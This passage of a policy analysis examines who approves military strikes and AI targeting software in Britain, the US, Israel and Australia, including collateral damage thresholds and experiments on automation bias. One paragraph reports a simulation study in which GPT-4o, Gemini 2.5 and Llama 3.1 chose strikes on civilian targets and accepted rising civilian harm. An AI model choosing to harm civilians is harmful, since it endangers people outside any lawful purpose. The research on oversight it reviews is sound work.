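Britain publishes its targeting principles without figures. The UK Government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2024) lists what a commander should consider, including the importance and urgency of the target, the intelligence about its use, the civilians nearby and the risk to British troops. It does not identify who approves the strike. When asked in Parliament how it estimates casualties, the UK Ministry of Defence replied that it had adopted a standard collateral damage method, but gave no figures. In November 2025 an MP asked what changes the defence secretary had made to the Royal Navy's rules of engagement. In the reply, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2025), the minister Al Carns declined to give details on grounds of national security.

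There is a fair case for keeping T secret, since an enemy who knew it could put enough civilians around a headquarters to exceed it. But Parliament then cannot check whether the defence secretary has raised T or handed more decisions to officers.

The best public evidence of which strikes British ministers decide on themselves concerns where a strike takes place and whether it targets a named person. In August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, when the Commons had approved strikes only in Iraq. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, had authorised the strike. He told a parliamentary committee that it was novel because British forces were not militarily involved in Syria and the government had said they would not be.

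British crews working inside American drone units had a similar geographical limit. According to a press report reproduced in the MHAC's *Reaper Drone* (2021), a 2014 order from the head of the armed forces restricted their drone operations to Afghanistan unless ministers approved otherwise. A 2016 order relaxed this limit by allowing exceptions in which embedded troops could attack targets that MPs had not approved. The order became public only through legal proceedings, so Parliament could not debate the change when it happened.

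### Israel before and after October 2023

Israel's change is the sharpest on record. The main account is a New York Times investigation based on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 people. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises it. In earlier Gaza operations, officers approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would die. They sometimes accepted up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more.

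At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel, Israel's high command let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that could each endanger up to 20 civilians. The order covered thousands of locations and included lower-priority Hamas members whom Israel had not previously treated as high-value targets. Senior officers approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100 civilians, but only on a few occasions, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn.

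A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day. This addressed a weakness in the formula, which applies to each strike separately. With a limit of 20 civilians per strike and no daily cap, officers could approve 1,000 strikes that endangered 20,000 people in total without referring any. The cap would have stopped them after 25 such strikes in a day. The military removed it two days later. Israeli sources described the cap as a precaution, while Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought officers might have read it as a quota.

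The military raised T just as its estimates, Ĉ, became less reliable. Ynet describes officers often relying on a simple statistical model, based mainly on phone activity across a wide area, whereas in earlier operations they had tracked the people in a particular building.

The use of warnings also changed, as one man's case shows. In 2014 the military phoned neighbours and fired a small warning munition before it bombed the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The warnings let everyone escape, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the military gave no warning before it bombed a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 of his relatives.

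The Israeli military confirmed that the approval rules had changed, but maintained that its methods remained lawful and the circumstances were unprecedented. From November 2023, it reportedly halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in strikes on low-priority targets. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count fits the theory that the looser threshold led to more deaths, but it cannot separate the threshold's effect from the effects of more bombs, missing warnings and poorer estimates.

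### Targets that never trigger a referral

All these thresholds depend on the target file correctly identifying the building. Suppose software helps produce 1,000 targets for the start of a campaign, and the database lists them all as military. Of these, 990 are military, but the other 10 are civilian buildings, each with 40 people inside, misclassified because of old or mistaken records. The best-known real case of a misrecorded building is the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026.

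Suppose T is 10. Planners look for civilians near the target but assume that the people inside a barracks are soldiers, so Ĉ is near zero for the 10 misrecorded buildings. K does not help either, because the file lists a school as a barracks, which is not a protected category. None of the 10 strikes goes to a higher approver, although together they endanger 400 people. The strikes that do go up are those where somebody already knew about the civilians, such as a strike on a real barracks next to some flats, where planners estimate 12.

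Including the chance of a mistake in the estimate would not fix this unless that chance were high. Let p be the probability that the record is wrong and N the number of people inside if it is. Assuming the strike would kill everyone there, the chance of a mistake adds p × N expected deaths. With 10 errors in 1,000 files, p is 1 percent, and the addition is 0.01 × 40, or 0.4, far below T, which is 10. For this addition alone to reach T, p would have to be T ÷ N, or 25 percent.

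Even if T were 1, p would have to reach 2.5 percent before a strike was referred, so planners who knew only the average error rate would still refer none of the 10. They would refer a strike only if they had reason to suspect its particular file. Lowering T helps with harm that staff expect, but does very little about buildings they have misidentified.

### How many files a minister can read

The alternative, having someone senior review all 1,000 files, would be slow. If a serious review takes 10 minutes, a minister who sets aside two hours a day can review 12 files a day, or 1.2 percent of the total, and would need nearly three months to finish.

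If the minister picked 12 files at random, there would be about an 11 percent chance that at least one concerned a misrecorded building. Under the referral rule the chance is zero, because those files are never referred to the minister. Even if a random sample included such a file, it is doubtful that the minister would spot the error if nothing in the file suggested one.

The armed forces as a whole can manage this workload. Reviewing 1,000 files at 10 minutes each takes about 167 hours, which 21 officers could complete in one eight-hour shift. At the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer recalled spending on Lavender's output, a single officer would finish in under six hours. The time an officer spends on each file is therefore partly a staffing choice, even if commanders present it as a necessity of war.

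Software makes this harder because it gives the minister more strikes to review but no more time to review them. If 12 strikes a day exceed T and better software doubles that to 24, the minister can spend five minutes on each, let half of them wait, or raise T. Delaying strikes is unpopular in a war. A senior Israeli officer gave roughly this reason for the October 2023 change, telling the New York Times that the need for thousands of strikes in a short time had forced the military to decentralise approvals that senior commanders usually kept. T may therefore reflect workload as much as a government's view of how many civilian deaths deserve a minister's attention.

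### Central approval, delay and micromanagement

Officers have long objected to politicians choosing targets. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers reviewed proposed bombing targets at Tuesday lunches, and critics still treat this as the classic case of micromanagement. Politicians rarely have the training to judge a target file, and some targets move while they deliberate.

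Israel had previously required political approval to kill a senior figure. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence minister, Israel Katz, approved such killings in advance to avoid delay. A senior official told Ynet that intelligence required action within minutes and that there was "no time to wait for approvals." The Washington Examiner's *Israeli leadership give military blank check to target any Iranian official* (2026), citing Israeli television, also reports that the aim was to avoid delay.

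However, a government can decide to kill someone long before it knows where he will be. Reuters (2026) reported that, according to Katz, Israel decided in November 2025 to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and planned to do it about six months later. Khamenei died on 28 February, in the first hours of the war. Under the American rules of 2013, officials also approved names in advance and reviewed them every year, but left the timing to the operating agency.

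The March 2026 order went further because it named no one. EWN's *Israel says killed Iran intel chief, tells military to hunt down officials* (2026) quotes Katz as saying that it covered any senior Iranian official "for whom the intelligence and operational circle has been closed." The military therefore decides who counts as senior and when the intelligence is good enough. Katz and Netanyahu announced the order publicly, so they answer for it, but they did not weigh the case for killing each official it covers.

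A government can reserve a decision for its leader even when time is short. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, though he or she might have only minutes to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise a launch, so the defence minister is not the approver in either country. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments can reserve this decision partly because it almost never arises. Conventional strikes number in the thousands, and troops under fire cannot wait for a minister's approval. Even under Biden's stricter rules, American regional commands could usually authorise defensive strikes without asking the White House.

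It is harder to establish whether central approval prevents bad strikes. It gives people outside the operation a chance to object. According to a leaked study described by CBS News, commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, for American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, and a single dissent stopped the strike. They also needed two independent forms of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and no intelligence that contradicted this. These intelligence requirements would probably do more than the president's approval to prevent a strike on a building that was recorded wrongly. Requiring seven approvals can also make each approver less careful, if each assumes that the others have checked, and makes it harder to establish afterwards whose mistake it was.

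Central approval seems worth the delay for rare strikes that staff can plan ahead and that could start a war or kill a head of state. It is a poor way to find the 10 misrecorded buildings. A minister probably achieves more there by setting rules for all 1,000 files, or by refusing to field unreliable software, than by reading 12 files. The rules can include a minimum review time. In the example, cutting that minimum from 10 minutes to five would save about 83 hours of officers' time, and the collateral damage estimates would not change.

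## Who approves an AI system before it is used

A defence minister who cannot read a thousand target files can still influence all of them by deciding which software the forces may use. System approval is permission, given before any particular strike, to develop, buy or field an AI system. Whoever gives it can insist on features that would be hard to add during a campaign. In the warehouse example, they could refuse to approve the program until its screen displayed the age of each library entry and the areas no sensor had covered.

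Approving a system means judging how it behaves over many cases. Tests can show that about 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, but they cannot show whether a recommendation to strike a particular warehouse is one of them. Whoever approves the strike still has to check that. A mistake can get past both approvals if the people approving the software assume that officers will catch its errors, while the officers assume that somebody has tested the software thoroughly.

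### Which software the British rules cover

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces. It is policy, not statute, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. Its cover note describes the directive as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet.

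The UK Ministry of Defence's directive lists object recognition for surveillance and "decision support toolsets" among the software it covers. The toolsets include programs that propose courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. A British program that recommends targets therefore has to go through the same process as the AI in an armed drone. The directive does not list search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools. AI that was already running when the directive appeared only "should" comply as far as possible.

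A few requirements address the ways software can mislead an approver. When staff use AI to produce a document or image, they must state this on it. Where a program gives an operator "advice", the project team should identify the operator's other sources and where they come from, to find out how much influence the program will have. For the warehouse, this might have revealed that the officer would see only the file. But the check is only recommended, and the team does it for the system in general, not for each strike.

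### When a case goes to a minister

Every project must start with an ethical risk assessment. The team rates each use of the AI by combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, and the rating determines who has to approve it:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
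| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate further |

The second permanent secretary is a senior civil servant, so a minister approves a system only if it is rated critical or severe, and even then only "by exception". The directive does not define that term. The directive's fourth section, on governance, adds no other condition for involving a minister. Under that section, each organisation's annual statement of ethical assurance goes to the second permanent secretary.

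No type of software goes to a minister automatically, even if it helps to choose people to kill. The directive singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, and AI in novel or contentious applications for "special attention". However, this only means that a system is referred to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if the ethical risk is high enough. It is unclear whether a program that recommends a target but does not release the weapon counts as AI in kinetic effects.

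Under the directive, a project can go to a central committee or to ministers because of its ethical risk, even if its budget is too small to send it there. This is a real strength of the system, because large defence projects usually go to senior people on the basis of cost, and targeting software can be cheap compared with a warship while affecting far more strikes.

The directive recommends, but does not require, that the level of approval depend on the residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose that 10 percent of a program's recommendations are wrong and that the main safeguard is an officer who checks each one. If officers catch nine errors in ten, as intended, 1 percent of recommendations are both wrong and approved. If they catch only three in ten, the figure is 7 percent. A team that follows the directive's advice will use 1 percent unless it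 has evidence that the check works less well than intended. That could lower the program's rating from severe to major, and the case would then no longer reach the second permanent secretary, let alone a minister, even though nobody had measured how many errors officers catch.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the public part of the directive contains no scoring scale, which the ministry left to a second part. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* from September 2024 describe a draft toolkit in which teams first answer a short set of questions. Teams whose projects score medium or above then consult specialists, and high-scoring projects need more senior approval.

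### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each major organisation within UK defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and by September 2024 there were 18. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on their work, lists organisations as different as the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office.

These officers make sure that their organisation has the right processes, training and routes for passing problems upwards. Despite the title, they do not normally approve AI systems. The report calls their role "strategic and facilitative" and states that they are not responsible for technical delivery or for assuring or deploying individual systems. Project teams manage most risks locally and pass on the serious ones.

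The role comes closest to approval when a system moves from development to operational use. The officer in the receiving organisation must then understand and accept the risk of using it. British forces usually fight alongside allies, and when they adopt AI that another country built, the officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

If the program that flagged the warehouse had gone through this process, a parliamentary committee could ask the senior officer why the organisation had trusted its procedures. The officer might not know why the program confused families with munitions, so the committee would also need to question the people who chose the training data and the tests. The directive requires each project to identify these people, and to analyse how it divides work between humans and machines so that there is no "accountability gap". In principle, investigators should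 find several names in the records. That would help with the problem of many hands, though a list of contributors would not show how much each was to blame.

In October 2025 the ministry judged its own implementation of responsible AI to be "at a formative stage". It reported gaps in skills, data management and governance, and found that larger organisations needed dedicated teams to support their senior officers. Its report summarises the officers' annual statements instead of publishing them, so Parliament cannot see which organisation had which gap.

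### Tailoring the British requirements

The directive allows for AI systems that cannot meet all of its requirements. For example, engineers can usually trace each function of ordinary software back to a written requirement, but they often cannot do this with machine learning. In such cases, the team may tailor the directive but must assess and manage the extra risk.

Some flexibility of this kind seems unavoidable, but the paragraphs on tailoring do not require a public record or name anyone who must agree to it. They allow tailoring where compliance "may not be possible", which ought to exclude requirements that are merely slow or expensive. However, a team under pressure to deliver might decide that collecting independent test data in time is impossible, and it is not obvious who would overrule the team.

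Even with tailoring, the organisation must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, and keep it halted until it can manage the risk. Somebody must notice the harm before the organisation can use this power.

### The American senior review

The United States reviews a narrower range of systems, but at a more senior level. The Pentagon issued *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explained that the directive requires senior officials to review any autonomous weapon that does not meet specific exemptions, in addition to the testing that every weapon goes through. The exemptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks.

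The weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The under secretaries are Senate-confirmed political appointees, so Congress can question them about a choice they made personally. The secretary of defence does not take part in either review.

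In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of this process, but not the legal review. In 2023 Breaking Defense reported an earlier statement that no system had ever been required to undergo the senior review. It suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or any that were had received waivers. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The review may deter bad proposals even if no system has had to undergo it, but there is little evidence on record that it has improved a weapon.

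Most decision support falls outside the review. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a human selects the targets it attacks. Such a weapon does not need senior review, even if it finds possible targets, alerts the operator to them and ranks them. A separate program that ranks targets for many different weapons may not count as a weapon system at all. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat a software kill chain, the linked programs that lead from a detection to an attack, as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but reviewers would have to decide which components belong to the system, because the same databases and maps are also used for logistics and rescue work.

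These rules may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. One aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how he would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The directive's definitions determine which systems the officials have to review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating those definitions over replacing them.

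For a time, a supplier's contract also limited use. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures. There is a reasonable democratic argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use software, and it is stronger when the government sets demanding standards for approving systems.

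### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

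Whether a decision-support system needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I depends on whether it counts as a "means or method of warfare". The argument against review is that a program that ranks targets injures nobody by itself, and states do not review binoculars or maps. The argument for review is that a force that lets software draw up most of its target list has arguably adopted a new method of choosing whom to attack. The argument for review is more convincing where officers have little time or information to disagree with the software. But the treaty leaves the decision to each state and does not require it to publish the result.

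Even a thorough review would answer only part of the question. Lawyers might conclude that forces can lawfully use the warehouse program as long as officers verify each recommendation. That opinion would be correct, but it would not help the families if the officers later had 20 seconds to check each target.

### Australia's accountable officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, covers all AI in Australia's armed forces and defence department, from research to disposal, so it applies to decision support. The signals intelligence agency follows its own rules.

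The central official is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable person who answers for an AI capability at its current stage of its life cycle. When the capability moves from purchase to service, for example, a different officer takes over. The outgoing officer must first record the system's risks, limits and controls, and both officers must document the transfer. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable.

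This is clearer than the British arrangement because each system always has one named official, whereas a British senior officer oversees a whole organisation. But it is also weaker, because the published settings have no risk ratings that would send the most dangerous systems to a more senior person, and they never require a minister's approval. A capability manager could presumably accept the risks of a targeting program without asking a minister. The settings do list outside bodies that can examine such a decision, including parliamentary committees and the auditor-general.

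Personnel must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when AI in a weapon system needs an Article 36 review. An analytical program can miss this step if nobody classes it as part of a weapon, but the other settings still apply to it.

### What each policy asks of humans

The three governments describe human involvement in similar terms but make different commitments. The British government promises "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Australian settings make human judgement and accountability "central", but leave the Accountable Officer to choose a suitable control model. The options include direct human oversight and "machine-machine teaming".

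Control sounds stricter than judgement. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area has exercised judgement even if nobody can recall the weapon, whereas control presumably requires some way to affect what happens next. In practice, the British phrase loses much of this strictness because the ministry decides what involvement suits the context. None of the three policies requires a person to examine each target. The Pentagon has said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This appears stricter, but it comes from a press statement, and the Pentagon can decide which decisions are critical.

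British policy may loosen further. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which Al Carns, by then the armed forces minister, insisted that there must be a human in the loop but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances. If the ministry adopts this idea, it will need to rate its existing systems again, because any rating that counted an officer's check as a safeguard would be wrong for a system that could attack without that check.

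### Updates after approval

A supplier can replace the model inside a decision-support system overnight, even after the system has entered service. JSP 936 requires a new ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that the risk has changed. After retraining a model, teams must also involve users in testing. For software that keeps learning during use, plans "should", rather than must, include a way to control the changes. The American directive requires new testing if a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

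Whether an updated system is reassessed may depend on which changes a team regards as material. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 ordinary buildings and 1,000 weapons stores. The approved version misses 200 of the stores and wrongly flags 100 ordinary buildings. After an update, it misses only 100 stores but wrongly flags 200 ordinary buildings. Both versions make 300 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is the same, about 97 percent. A team that monitors only overall accuracy would see no reason for a new assessment, although twice as many ordinary buildings could end up on the target list.

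An approval can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. A program that the ministry approved for planning supply routes might later help to find an enemy's supply depots. The directive therefore requires a new review of human control and responsibility whenever the context of use changes. A harder problem arises when many small programs, each with a minor rating, contribute to one target file through a network such as the Digital Targeting Web. Teams must consider how failures could spread between connected systems, but no single rating measures the programs' combined effect on an approver.

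### Urgency and exemptions

In June 2026 the head of the British armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (UK Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). According to Drone Wars UK, the task force has £100 million, and ministers have given it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls".

It is not clear whether the task force's exemptions cover the controls in JSP 936. If they cover only purchasing rules, the task force still has to rate its projects and get the usual approvals. If they also cover JSP 936, ministers have themselves decided that some AI can skip those steps, and they should answer for that decision even if they never see the systems. An MP could find out by asking for a list of the exemptions.

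The American waiver is better designed in this respect because it specifies which official can grant it and under what condition, and it preserves the legal review. Its weakness is that Congress cannot ask about a waiver the Pentagon does not disclose.

### The lapse of the British ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to bring in expertise and criticism from universities, industry and civil society. The panel helped write the ethical principles behind JSP 936. It met several times a year under the second permanent secretary and had no power to make decisions, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*.

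The UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel met only twice in 2025, in February and on 3 December. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair at the December meeting, and that the ministry had yet to confirm who would chair the panel in future. Members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule.

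Much of that meeting concerned decision support in targeting. Members warned that AI might leave people fewer opportunities to influence its output, and wanted the ministry to create ways for people to disagree with the machine. They also pointed out that programs used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. One suggestion was to track where different AI systems had contributed to a series of small actions, and how people had checked them.

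That was reportedly the panel's last meeting. The ministry has since replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group, which had reportedly not met by November 2026. This does not change the formal approval process, because the panel never had a vote and JSP 936 does not require its advice. But the panel had brought outside critics together with the officials who write the rules, and it published its minutes. During the months without a meeting, the ministry had no working panel of outsiders to consult while it considered whether humans should always choose targets.

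## Whether the approver's check catches the software's errors

A British project team can lower its software's risk rating by counting an officer's check as a safeguard, and the American senior review does not cover most decision support software because a human selects the targets. Both rules assume that the human can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems have received little scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" about the human role.

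Military leaders make the same assumption in public. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, written during the war with Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote, while AI tools could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

Automation bias leads an approver to accept bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Rejecting more recommendations does not by itself make the approver's check better. An officer who rejected 40 percent of recommendations at random would stop 40 percent of the mistaken strikes, but also 40 percent of the strikes on valid targets.

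### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

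Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. But their main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how much the adviser influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants also had good reason to want help, because in practice rounds with no time limit they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

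Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured errors directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They put 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 people online through a simulated drone mission of 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

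When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. They also reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 62 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds 65 percent of the time even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

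Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task, identifying a target from memory after a fraction of a second, bears no resemblance to real military procedures. But the experiment does show how people behave when they have only a weak impression of their own to weigh against a machine's assessment. An approver whose file contains only the software's conclusion has no independent impression to weigh against it.

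### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

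This is encouraging, but it does not show that cadets caught more than 90 percent of the AI's errors, because the measure counts people who changed their answer to match wrong advice. It seems to leave out those who were wrong from the start and heard the AI agree. In untimed practice the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. If they began the wrong-advice trials at that rate and 8 percent then switched to the wrong answer, about 69 percent would have ended up right. By that rough estimate, they would have missed about three in ten of the AI's errors, even though the picture contained the answer.

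Kahn and colleagues also classed about 45 percent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis appears to include trials in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 519 expected if 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and an AI adviser in 44 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

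Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an account of what appears to be the same research. In that account, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias. They call the work a single study with clear limitations.

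This research used soldiers and a realistic system, so it deserves more weight than the drone game as evidence of how armed forces regard targeting software. It counts seriously against the claim that soldiers simply do what the machine recommends. However, the reported results compare approval rates for two sources of information, so they do not show that the strikes the soldiers refused were the mistaken ones. Detailed information that makes an officer less suspicious of a good recommendation might also do the same for a bad one.

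Researchers on an Australian Army Research Centre project observed participants in realistic simulations instead of only surveying them. They found that people working with a decision-support system may not always give its data any weight, and called for more research into when users believe such data. An officer who ignores the system altogether won't be misled by its errors, but will also miss its warnings.

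Some of an approver's decisions have no correct answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, at almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, even if more soldiers died, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

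Every cadet in that study received the advice, so they cannot be compared with cadets who answered the question twice without it. The result is still relevant to judgements of proportionality, because if these change so easily, it matters which considerations the software shows last.

The study whose participants most resemble headquarters staff is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a survey experiment conducted in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But he measured the trust officers reported, which may differ from how they would act at the end of a 12-hour shift.

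None of these experiments included a minister. A minister has less training in reading a target file than a West Point graduate, and probably less practice with the software. That makes the civilian results somewhat more relevant to ministers than to officers, though ministers have advisers who can check things for them.

### Mistakes people make without software

The participants were often wrong before any machine advised them. In the drone experiments they misidentified 28 percent of targets in the laboratory and 35 percent online. The cadets got 23 percent of their practice aircraft wrong.

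Rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

A fair comparison is between the errors that remain after the human check and those people would have made without the software. Suppose analysts working without software get 15 percent of their targets wrong, and software with a human check gets 6 percent wrong. The software then makes less than half as many mistakes per target. But if it produces 1,000 targets in the time analysts would produce 200, the total number of mistakes rises from 30 to 60.

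Language models may introduce their own errors. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three chose civilian targets in some simulations. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average civilian harm that the models accepted also rose as a crisis went on. Newer models have since replaced all three. No human reviewed the models' choices, so the study doesn't measure how many such errors an officer would catch, but it suggests that the choice of model affects how many reach the officer.

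### Why a check fails

Lack of time is the most common explanation for missed errors. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) writes that people defer to automated systems more under the pressure and stress typical of war, and warns that a human in the loop can become "ornamental". In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that using AI to speed up targeting encourages people to rely on outputs that nobody has verified. The best-known example, the 20-second check of Lavender's output, is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

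The experiments only partly support this explanation. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds, but those rounds hid parts of the aircraft as well as limiting time. In the drone game, participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, but they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, because the image no longer contained the symbol they were trying to remember.

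That points to a different cause, the lack of an independent source. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft and mostly resisted it when it was wrong, whereas the drone players had nothing to compare it with and mostly followed it. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is not proof, but it fits the warehouse example. The officer would not discover the families inside by spending another ten minutes on the same file, but might by seeing drone video through the door.

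Statements of confidence also affect how closely people check. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested than when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement, which it would be in real life if the description were true. But the researchers set the correctness of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. A reassuring label from a supplier could influence officers in the same way. None of these experiments tested a score for each target, such as "87 percent likely to be a weapons store", which an officer might find even harder to question.

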